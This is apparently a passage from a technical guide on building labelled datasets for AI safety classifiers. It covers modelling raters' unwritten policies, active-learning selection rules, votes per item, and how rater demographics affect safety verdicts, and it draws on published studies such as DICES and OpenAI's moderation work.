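OpenAI has since rewritten the document, so these rates may no longer apply. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice and notes that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which would make them little help to a judge in hard cases.

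### Inferring a rater's unwritten policy

Raters may also follow rules nobody wrote down. Oesterling and colleagues try to recover these rules with *annotator policy models*, small models that each learn to predict one rater's verdicts from that rater's past labels.

The analysis began with BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and AI replies with safety labels. GPT-4o listed the safety-related words and phrases in it, and merging similar ones left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. The marks show whether a text mentions ammunition, but not whether the mention is harmful. Any difference between two raters' policy models should therefore come from how the raters treat the same content.

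One version of the policy model gives each concept a weight:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃))).

Here c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, b sets the starting point, and no weight w can be negative. A text starts out as safe, and each concept can only push it towards unsafe. Another version learns a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. To compare two raters, the developer looks for concepts or rules that appear in one policy model but not the other.

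Oesterling and colleagues validated the method in a test with known answers. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it labelled as "Alice" and drugs as safe when it labelled as "Bob", and the policy models learned the difference from the labels alone. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that a policy model relied on. In most cases the annotator's new verdict matched the policy model's prediction, but some of the edits were poor and only added a disclaimer.

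The remaining check tested how accurately the policy models predicted their annotators' labels on new texts. The five annotators were all AI models, two GPT-4o and three Qwen. On BeaverTails replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, each pair of annotators gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples, and the policy models mispredicted their annotators' labels on 17–29%. Because the policy models were wrong about as often as two annotators conflicted, or more often, they can't reliably explain why a particular item is contested. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, the rule-based version caught only 48–62% of the texts that its annotator had flagged.

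The method is more useful for finding patterns across many items. Oesterling and colleagues applied it to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They compared each person's rules with rules learned from experts' labels. Some people flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot's reply was fine. They rated the whole conversation instead of the reply, a plain error that clearer instructions could fix. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without rejecting what the user had said, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts passed those replies, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

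Groups of raters also differed. College-educated raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, while raters with less education considered it safe. The rules show what people disagree about but not why, and 350 labels per person is not much to learn from, so a developer should treat each rule as a hypothesis and test it. For example, to find out whether a rater is judging the whole conversation, the developer could change only the user's message, keeping a reply that suits both versions equally well, and see whether the verdict changes.

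### Why more labels can't repair an unclear policy

Extra labels help when raters make random mistakes. If each rater independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time with three raters and 0.9% with five. This works because the item has a right answer that most raters will give.

Now suppose the policy is unclear, and 60% of the available raters read it in a way that makes a reply harmful. A majority of three raters would flag the reply 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 would flag it 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the verdict look far more certain, but the developer has learned only how this group reads the policy. If the developer hired from a group in which only 40% read it that way, a majority of 101 would decline to flag the reply 98% of the time.

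*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) provides an example from outside AI safety. AI models rewrote news articles as stories told by a particular narrator, such as a victim or a neighbour. AI judges decided whether each story distorted the facts and, if so, whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. The researchers then relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed.

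The researchers were unanimous on 13 of 32 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether there was a distortion (kappa 0.38). They were unanimous on only 2 of 18 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion was justified (kappa −0.07). One researcher considered the change justified in 15 of those 18 cases, while another considered it unjustified in 12. The sample is tiny, and Park and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Still, a majority vote on the second group would depend heavily on who was voting.

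Safety teams can split their questions in the same way. "Does the reply name a weakness in the router?" is a question of fact, which more labels or an expert can help answer. "Is it acceptable to name one to this user?" depends on the policy. If raters agree on the first question but not the second, the money is better spent on rewriting the policy and having new raters label the same items to see whether disagreement falls.

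Even then, higher agreement doesn't prove that the new policy is better. One team interviewed by Harvey and colleagues was labelling sexist stereotypes in trial transcripts, and chose longer passages because this would increase agreement. A suggestion about a woman's sex life that came up three times in one exchange then counted only once, even though repeating it probably made it more damaging.

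## How to choose which items to label for training

Once a policy is clear enough for careful raters to agree on most items, more labels can improve a classifier. But labelling all 100,000 exchanges in the running example would take 4,000 hours, so the developer has to choose which ones to label. *Active learning* means choosing the next items to label by how much each label should improve the model. In practice, this usually means picking the items that are hardest for the current model. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it helps less when those items are also hard for people.

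### The labelling loop

The most common version, as IEEE's *Active learning* explains, starts from a large pool of unlabelled items. The developer then follows these steps:

1. Label a small starting set and train a first model on it. (A prompted AI judge can also serve as the first model.)
2. Run the model on the whole pool and score how uncertain it is about each item.
3. Select the most uncertain items.
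4. Have raters label them.
5. Retrain the model on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the model's agreement with raters on separate test items levels off, or when the budget runs out.

The default way to score items is *uncertainty sampling*, which has three common forms. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives to its most likely label, p₂ the probability of the next most likely, and so on, then

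least confidence = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The developer selects the items with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. With only two labels, all three rules pick the items whose probability of being harmful is closest to 0.5.

With more than two labels, margin sampling and entropy sampling can pick different items. Suppose a model chooses among the four actions from He and colleagues (allow, warn, review and refuse), and gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for one item and 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 for another. Margin sampling picks the first item, because its top two probabilities differ by 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the second. Entropy sampling picks the second, because its entropy is 1.92 bits, compared with 1.14 for the first. Margin sampling is therefore better for sharpening one boundary,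 such as the one between allow and warn.

*Query by committee* uses several models instead of one. The developer might train five classifiers on different random portions of the labels and select the items on which they disagree most. A common measure is

vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C),

where C is the number of models, V(y) is the number that vote for label y, and the sum runs over all the labels. With five models, vote entropy is 0 bits for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

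Committee-based selection picks items on which classifiers trained on samples of the same labels disagree. These classifiers usually disagree because the labels so far don't settle how to treat the item, and another label helps to settle it. Disagreement between a rater, an AI judge and a safety classifier isn't always of this kind. The rater and the judge may disagree because they relied on different clauses of the policy, and then another label only adds a vote without settling which clause applies.

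### The best case

Suppose we could place every reply on a severity scale from 0 to 1, all replies above some unknown threshold were harmful, and raters never made mistakes. The developer could then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. If the reply at 0.5 is harmful, the threshold is below 0.5, so the next reply to label is the one at 0.25. If that one is safe, the next is at 0.375.

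Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, show that the error in locating the threshold after n well-chosen labels is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so nine or ten labels locate it to within one part in 1,000. With randomly chosen replies, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and the same precision takes roughly 1,000 labels. To halve the error, the developer needs one more chosen label or twice as many random ones.

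Halving still works well when raters make mistakes, provided that they are right clearly more than half the time, even right next to the threshold. The developer keeps a running estimate of how likely the threshold is to be at each point on the scale. Each new label goes to the reply that splits this probability in half, and the answer shifts the estimate without ruling anything out. For one version of this method, the extra errors compared with the best possible threshold are at most

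2 × (½ + ½√(1 − 4μ²))^(n/2),

where μ is how far the raters' accuracy is above 50%. If they are right 80% of the time, μ is 0.3, and about 145 labels guarantee an extra error rate below one in 1,000. If they are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee takes about 1,500.

### When labels near the threshold are coin flips

Repeated halving puts nearly all the labels near the threshold, where real raters are usually least reliable. In the noisy-perception model from earlier, a rater has a 50% chance of flagging a reply exactly at the threshold, so a label there gives no information about which side the reply is on.

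Castro and Nowak describe how quickly labels become reliable away from the threshold with a number κ (the Greek letter kappa, unrelated to the agreement statistic). If η(x) is the chance that a rater flags a reply of severity x, and θ is the threshold, then near the threshold

|η(x) − ½| ≈ c × |x − θ|^(κ−1),

where c is a constant. When κ is 1, the chance of a flag jumps at the threshold, as in the cases above. When κ is 2, it passes through 50% in a straight line, as it does in the noisy-perception model. Castro and Nowak consider this the most relevant case in practice. Higher values mean a wider zone of near coin flips.

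For κ above 1, the extra errors fall at best in proportion to

n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with chosen labels, and

n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with random ones.

When κ is 2, these are 1/n and 1/n^(2/3). The formulas leave out constants, so they show how fast the number of labels a developer needs grows, but not the total. The table shows the factor by which the number of labels must increase to cut the extra errors to a tenth.

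| Labels near the threshold | Chosen labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No errors (κ = 1) | 3 or 4 more labels | 10 times as many |
| Reliability rises in a straight line (κ = 2) | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Flatter (κ = 3) | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Much flatter (κ = 10) | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |
| Almost all coin flips (κ → ∞) | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

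At κ = 2, the random sample has to grow about three times as much as the chosen one, and at κ = 10 only about 25% more. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* extends the rates to items with many features, where the boundary is a complicated surface instead of a point on a line. A more complicated boundary adds the same amount to both denominators, so both columns grow but the ratio between them stays at 10^(1/κ).

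Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that under this type of noise, the best active method always needs fewer labels than random sampling in the long run, but achieving that advantage is harder. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that Castro and Nowak's algorithm for thresholds requires knowing parameters of the noise, and *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) points out that nobody knows such parameters in practice. Many practical methods do well with the first few labels and then fall behind random sampling, which Castro and Nowak take as a sign that the early labels misdirected them.

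For a safety team, the best items to label are those the model is uncertain about but raters find easy. There are probably many of these, because Yin and colleagues found that a classifier score near 0.5 doesn't reliably indicate an intermediate case. Some of the items that uncertainty sampling picks will therefore be easy for a person. Clarifying the policy also helps, because κ gets closer to 1 when raters agree on items near the threshold.

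### Google's confusing pairs

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) is a much-quoted example of active learning in safety work. It describes how their team in Google's advertising business trained models to recognize ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait.

A language model with a short prompt first labels a large number of ads as clickbait or benign. Software then clusters similar ads separately within each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two. The software searches each overlap for pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads.

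A random portion of the experts' labels is used to fine-tune the model, and the rest are used to test it. The fine-tuned model then relabels the ads, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested this on two tasks with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. The agreement figures in the table are Cohen's kappa.

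| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled items for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled items for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowdworkers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, chosen expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
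| 3.25B model, chosen expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a good deal on both tasks. The smaller model's agreement with experts did not improve, but it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. Every model stopped improving while its agreement with experts was still well below the experts' agreement with each other.

Krause and Chang attribute the figure of 10,000 in the title to larger models in Google's production systems, which they say use up to four orders of magnitude less data, but they publish no counts or scores for those systems. The cut measured in this experiment was still very large, from about 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450, a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The saving in money was probably smaller, because each expert label cost more and the experts also had to label the test items.

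It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right items, because the expert labels were more accurate than the crowd's and about 40% of the chosen ads were violations, compared with about 5% in the crowdsourced sets. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained on a few hundred expert labels with the same balance but no search for confusing pairs. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when the experts' kappa is above about 0.8.

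The test sets were also small. With 150 items, a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the size of the gain on the harder task is uncertain. The test items came from the confusing pairs, so the scores may not reflect how well the models handle ordinary ads.

### OpenAI's mixture of selection rules

An older system, from the days of GPT-3, shows how to combine active learning with other ways of choosing items. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The main difficulty was that harmful content was rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so a team labelling random prompts would find about one hateful threat in every 5,900.

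The team took a large random sample of traffic, scored it with the latest classifier, and chose items for labelling in three ways at once:

- at random, so that some of the data still resembled real traffic
- from items scoring above a threshold, to find likely violations
- from items scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

It then adjusted the mixture so that no single source dominated. It grouped items by some of their metadata and weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 items would get 10 times the weight of a group of 100, instead of 100 times.

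To test this, Markov and colleagues started two classifiers from the same 6,000 public examples. Over three rounds, each classifier received about 2,000 newly labeled items per round from a pool of 500,000. One classifier's items came from the mixture, and the other's were chosen at random. The last two columns apply the published rates to 6,000 labels.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of mixture picks | Expected in 6,000 random labels | Expected in 6,000 mixture labels |
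|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 89 | 1,532 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 | 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 | 40 |

About 40% of the mixture's picks were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random picks, and the classifier trained on the mixture's picks improved more in every category. The random picks included only two examples of hateful threats, which would probably be too few for a classifier to learn much from.

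The experiment doesn't show which of the three methods caused the increase. Picking high-scoring items, which targets violations rather than uncertainty, may account for much of it. Uncertain items would also contain more violations than average, because an item that scores 0.5 for a very rare harm is already highly suspicious. So the result is good evidence for choosing which items to label when violations are rare, but it provides little evidence about the value of uncertainty sampling in particular.

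For the rarest harms, even this found too few examples, so the team had GPT-3 write more and sent them to raters. This helped, but a much larger set of synthetic text, labelled automatically according to the prompt that produced it, made the classifier worse. In another test, the team added 69,000 synthetic examples designed to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a demographic group as hateful. The score for detecting hate rose from 0.42 to 0.55, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic raised the score to 0.84.

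### Hard examples or easy ones

Research on *data pruning* addresses the related question of which part of an existing labelled training set a model should train on. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that it is better to keep hard examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce.

This result comes from a simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples far from the boundary are easy, and examples close to it are hard. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, which a model with little data needs to learn first. Hard examples show its exact position, but they can lead to the wrong boundary if the model hasn't yet learned the rough one. An image classifier trained on small photographs showed the same switch from easy to hard examples being more useful as the amount of data grew. How much data counts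 as plentiful depends on the model. An image model that had already trained on a large collection could learn a smaller one as well from 10% of its images as from all of them. Hard examples may therefore become useful fairly early when a developer fine-tunes an existing language model.

The method depends on being able to tell which examples are hard. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the effect of ranking examples with a model whose decision boundary is tilted away from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees, cutting a very large data set below 24% of its original size brings no further improvement. With a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In this simple setting, those tilts correspond to models that misclassify about 6% and 11% of items (the angle divided by 180 degrees). So if the ranking model is wrong about one item in nine, discarding more than about half the data brings no further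 improvement.

The later paper *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compared four combinations of large and small data sets with good and bad labels. Training on only the hardest examples beat training on everything only when the data set was large and the labels were good. When the labels come from a flawed source but the ranking by difficulty is excellent, and the developer is keeping a fixed share of a large data set, it is best to keep the easiest examples. A slightly misplaced boundary mislabels mostly the items close to it, so the labels on easy examples are usually still right. For safety classifiers, this is a reason to avoid training heavily on near-threshold items with unreliable labels.

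Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models that solve mathematics problems, using other teams' results. A model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, while one trained on the full 59,000 scored 53.3%. The gap is only one of the competition's 30 questions, but matching the larger set with so few examples is still impressive. On the hardest questions, however, scores rose sharply with more data, from 28.4% after 1,000 examples to 64.9% after a million. These training sets came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of quality.

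*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives an extreme version of the result. For a linear model with N features and P training examples, where P is much larger than N, it is best to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 features and 100,000 examples, that means keeping 80. The error then falls in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P.

But this assumes perfect labels and a perfect ranking of difficulty, which requires already knowing the true boundary. Part of the gain also comes from fixing a weakness of squared-error loss, a training objective that works poorly for classification when the model uses all the data. Dohmatob finds that when examples are scarce, it is best to keep a share of the easiest ones if the ranking is excellent and to use all of them if it isn't.

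### What a selection rule can miss

**Outliers and bad labels.** An item can confuse a classifier because it is garbled or unlike anything else in the traffic, and labelling it teaches the model very little. Sorscher and colleagues found that many of the images their methods ranked as hardest were outliers. Mislabelled items also look hard, because the model's predictions keep disagreeing with the incorrect labels.

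Markov and colleagues check for mislabelled items by splitting the training set in two, training a model on each half, and using each model to score the other half. They then audit a random sample of the items where the model's score conflicts with the label. If more than 30% of the sample is mislabelled, they relabel all the conflicting items.

**Near-duplicates.** Similar items get similar scores. If 5,000 users try slight variations of one jailbreak and the classifier scores them all near 0.5, the 2,000 most uncertain items could all be versions of that jailbreak. The developer should group similar items first and limit how many it takes from each group. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects items for both usefulness and variety, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the selection. The algorithm is intended for ordinary training,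 not fine-tuning.

If a classifier confidently passes a harmful item, neither uncertainty sampling nor a search for high scores will find it. ShieldGemma 9B caught only 1% of the harmful finance items in Kang and colleagues' tests. A developer who used its scores to choose what to label could easily send raters almost no examples of insider trading, and the next version would have the same gap. Discarding easy examples can also make rare categories rarer. Every pruning method that Sorscher and colleagues tested on a large image collection increased class imbalance, and they had to restore part of the balance by hand.

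Random sampling finds the classifier's confident mistakes, but only common ones. For rare and severe harms, the developer needs examples that don't depend on the current classifier's scores. Experts can write them, testers can try to provoke them, and raters can search past incident reports for them.

**A biased first model.** Google's method has a similar weakness, because the first model's labels determine which pairs the experts see. If the model labels every ad of a certain type as benign, there may be no similar ad labelled clickbait to pair with those ads. The experts then never see that type, and the test set wouldn't reveal the omission because it comes from the same pairs. A committee of models helps only if at least one member labels the item correctly.

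### Splitting labels between chosen and random items

There is no established ratio of chosen to random items. Markov and colleagues changed their mixture over time and didn't publish the proportions. The percentages in the table are a reasonable starting point, but they are a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measured optimum.

| Situation | Random items | Uncertain items | Likely violations and rare harms |
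|---|---|---|---|
| First round, or a poor first model | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Later rounds, experts agree on uncertain items | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Experts don't agree on uncertain items | 50% | none until someone fixes the policy | 50% |

The first round uses random items because the model can't yet reliably identify hard ones, and because a model with few labels needs easy examples. In the running example, 90% of random items would be clear cases. To choose between the last two rows, two experts can independently label about 100 uncertain items before the team pays for more labels. Google's figure of 0.8 is a sensible target for the kappa between the two experts, though Google still saw a gain on its harder task at 0.78.

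Even on a small budget, each round should include at least 300 random items if possible. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a mistake the classifier makes on 1% of traffic. With 100 items, the chance is 63%.

If the developer has the budget for 2,000 labels in a later round, it would label 400 random items, 800 uncertain ones, and 800 likely violations or examples of rare harms. If all the uncertain items were intermediate cases, the current classifier would be wrong on about 240 of them. It would be wrong on about 16 of the random items, including about four clear cases. Those four are worth checking closely because they may belong to a type of mistake that the selection rules can't find.

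After a few rounds, the developer can check whether choosing items is worthwhile by repeating Markov and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. The developer would train one model on all the random labels so far and another on the same number of chosen labels, then compare them on a separate random test set with enough violations to measure recall. If the model trained on chosen labels isn't clearly better, the next round should include a larger share of random items.

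## How many raters an item needs, and which

A developer can use each additional vote to label a new item or to get a second opinion on one that already has a label. A second vote may correct the first, while a new item may teach the model something it hasn't seen. The better choice depends on what the labels are for and on whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views.

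### What extra votes buy when raters make mistakes

Suppose each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Votes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 3 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 7 |
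| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | about 15 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | about 65 |

Three votes per item are plenty when raters are 90% accurate, but they barely help when raters are 60% accurate. Collecting 65 votes instead would take more than two and a half hours of rater time per item, at 25 ratings an hour.

Real gains are usually smaller, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same items. In the running example, suppose a rater errs on 30% of the intermediate cases. If the chance of error is 30% on every case, a majority of three raters errs on 21.6%. If the chance is 10% on half the cases and 50% on the other half, one rater still errs on 30%, but a majority of three errs on 26.4%.

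### Buying the third vote only when it matters

The developer can take two votes on each item and buy a third only if they disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when the first two agree. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) describe this common crowdsourcing rule in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*.

In the running example, two raters with the usual error rates disagree on 1,782 clear cases and 4,200 intermediate ones. The developer buys 200,000 initial votes and 5,982 tie-breaking votes, or about 2.06 votes per item. That is 31% fewer than buying three votes for every item, and the majority verdicts are the same.

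Either way, 2,187 errors remain, compared with 3,900 from one vote each. Slightly more than half of the 1,713 corrections are on clear cases, where the extra votes fix raters' careless mistakes. But there are so many clear cases that each correction there takes about 105 extra votes, compared with about 17 on the intermediate cases. A developer with a rough severity score and a small budget should start with the intermediate cases.

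A small pilot can show how accurate the raters are. If two equally accurate raters make independent mistakes and split on a share s of items, each errs on a share

e = (1 − √(1 − 2s)) / 2.

A split rate of 42% gives an error rate of 30%, as in the example. The formula treats every split as a mistake, so it overstates the raters' error rate if they disagree about values.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to save votes. A model predicts whether a worker's answer will end up in the minority, and the system cancels the tasks most likely to produce minority answers before the worker starts them. In simulations on two sets of labelled images, it cancelled over 35% of repeat votes and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. Ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue during a shift helped to predict minority answers.

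This would be risky for safety labels. The method treats dissent from the majority as waste, so it could learn to cancel the votes of a rater who regularly notices harm that others miss.

### An old item or a new one

Lin, Mausam and Weld compared training a classifier on many items with one vote each and on fewer items with several votes each. When they simulated workers who were only 55% accurate, using several votes per item produced a better classifier on 5 of 12 real data sets.

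Flexible models such as decision trees gained most from repeat votes because they can learn a special rule for each wrong label. Simple linear models can't fit errors that closely, and they did better with more items instead of repeat votes. Repeat votes also lost their advantage as the budget grew. For a decision tree trained on labels from 75% accurate workers, single votes became better at about 60,000 votes. With 55% accurate workers, this happened at about 4,000 votes.

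One label per item is a sensible default for training if raters are fairly accurate. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which single labels on more items worked better than repeat labels for fine-tuning language models at realistic error rates, even though the flexibility of these models might seem to favour repeat labels.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate is to collect one vote per item. Lin, Mausam and Weld assume that test sets need more accurate labels, which is wrong for this common purpose.

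Only items on which the two classifiers disagree help to separate them. On these items, a label that is right with probability q matches the correct classifier with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, a net gain of 2q − 1. For raters who are 70% accurate, the net gain is 0.4. A majority of three such raters is 78.4% accurate, which raises the net gain to 0.568, or 1.42 times as much. But using the same number of votes to label three times as many items once each multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or about 1.73. Whatever the raters' accuracy, a majority of three never multiplies the net gain by more than 1.5. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and single votes consistently did better.

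The result assumes that new items are cheap. By the same approximation, if raters are 70% accurate, collecting three votes per item is better value once producing an item costs about as much as one vote. If the developer buys the third vote only when the first two disagree, the break-even cost of an item falls to about 0.4 times the cost of a vote. A long agent transcript or an attack written by an expert could easily cost more than that. The proof also assumes that raters are more often right than wrong on every item, which is false if most of them misread a clause.

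Single votes are less suitable for measuring how often a classifier errs. A classifier with the running example's true error rate of 3.9% would appear to be wrong 6.0% of the time if the developer tested it against single votes from equally fallible raters, and 4.8% of the time if the developer used majorities of three.

### When raters hold different views

When raters disagree about values, more votes only estimate how the population splits, with a standard error of

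√(p(1 − p)/K),

where p is the share who would flag the item and K is the number of raters. On an evenly split item, the standard error is 0.29 with three raters, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with 100. Ten raters can't reliably distinguish an even split from one of 70 to 30.

In simulations of image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement rose steeply with the first few raters and levelled off after six to eight. But when the raters belonged to two sizeable groups with different labelling conventions, agreement stayed low even with more raters.

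DICES, the safety ratings mentioned earlier, shows how much such splits can depend on who the raters are. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters judged the chatbot's last message in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. For one part of the collection, 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations. For the other, 123 Americans, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, all judged the same 350.

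The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 detailed safety questions, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe verdict. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds with cheerful encouragement. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

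A small panel could easily miss this difference between Black and White raters. Three raters drawn at random from the 104 would include no Black rater 47% of the time. By majority vote, a panel of three White raters would flag the conversation about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for a panel of three Black raters.

Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and the gap isn't typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, ratings didn't clearly vary by race or gender alone after the analysis accounted for raters' other characteristics. Combinations of the two mattered more, with South Asian women less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe and East Asian women less likely to call one unsafe. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption they gave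 fewer "unsafe" ones. Some groups were also tiny, such as the Indigenous group, which had only ten raters.

Adding one person from each ethnic group to a panel is therefore a poor fix. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 36% versus 70% on one item, a developer would need about 30 raters from each group. *Who and What* (2026) also notes that panels that reflect a whole population need many raters per item, and suggests focusing the budget on the items where raters' characteristics matter most. For other items, the developer can draw a new small set of raters each time from a large, varied pool. The verdict on each item will be noisy, but the average across items won't depend on the same few people.

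### Items against raters on a fixed budget

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to test whether a fixed number of labels should cover many items with few raters each or fewer items with many raters each. The researchers fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings and compared two simulated models, one that answered exactly as people would and one with random noise mixed into its answers. They looked for the smallest number of labels that would reveal the difference between the models, and for the number of raters per item that revealed it most clearly with that many labels.

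The table gives their results for three data sets at a noise level of 30%. The first measure is how often the model matches the most common answer to each item. The second compares the full spread of answers.

| Data set | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
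| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise spending on more items to test against the majority vote, and on more raters to test against the range of opinion. For the range of opinion, they often recommend more than ten raters per item, and they say about 1,000 labels can be enough.

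The general advice is sound, but the exact numbers are a poor guide. With 80 raters per item, 500 labels cover only six conversations, too few to test a safety policy. Six are enough in the simulation because the noise affects every item, whereas a real model might fail only on self-harm or only in one language. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit of adding raters may come from sampling the models more often. *Forest vs Tree* didn't check its results against newly collected ratings.

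It also assumed that votes on different items are independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Suppose raters' average flag rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If three people label the whole test set, differences in their strictness alone give the overall flag rate a standard error of 5.8 points, however large the test set is. With 30 people, the standard error is 1.8 points.

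Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave each one. For one measure of the spread of answers on DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. For the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

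The new method also changed the advice for DICES. Even without tracking raters across items, matching the most common answer took 5,000 labels and worked best with 40 raters per item, whereas the earlier method had suggested 1,000 labels and one rater. For the toxic comments, one rater per item was still best. The best number of raters therefore depends on the simulation method as well as the measure, so a developer should run a pilot with its own raters.

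Spreading votes thinly is better when the aim is to predict opinion about every item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra votes improved predictions of a panel's answers on three collections of emotion labels. The second extra vote on an item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading votes evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

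### Crowd workers, experts and AI judges

**Crowd workers** are the natural choice for measuring what users find acceptable, but they are less reliable at applying a detailed policy. In the 350-conversation part of DICES, the crowd's majority contradicted the in-house experts on 34% of conversations. On 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and on 4%, only the crowd did. Each conversation had so many raters that a shortage of votes can't explain a gap that large. The experts also wrote the raters' guidelines, so their verdicts are better evidence of what the policy means than of what offends the public.

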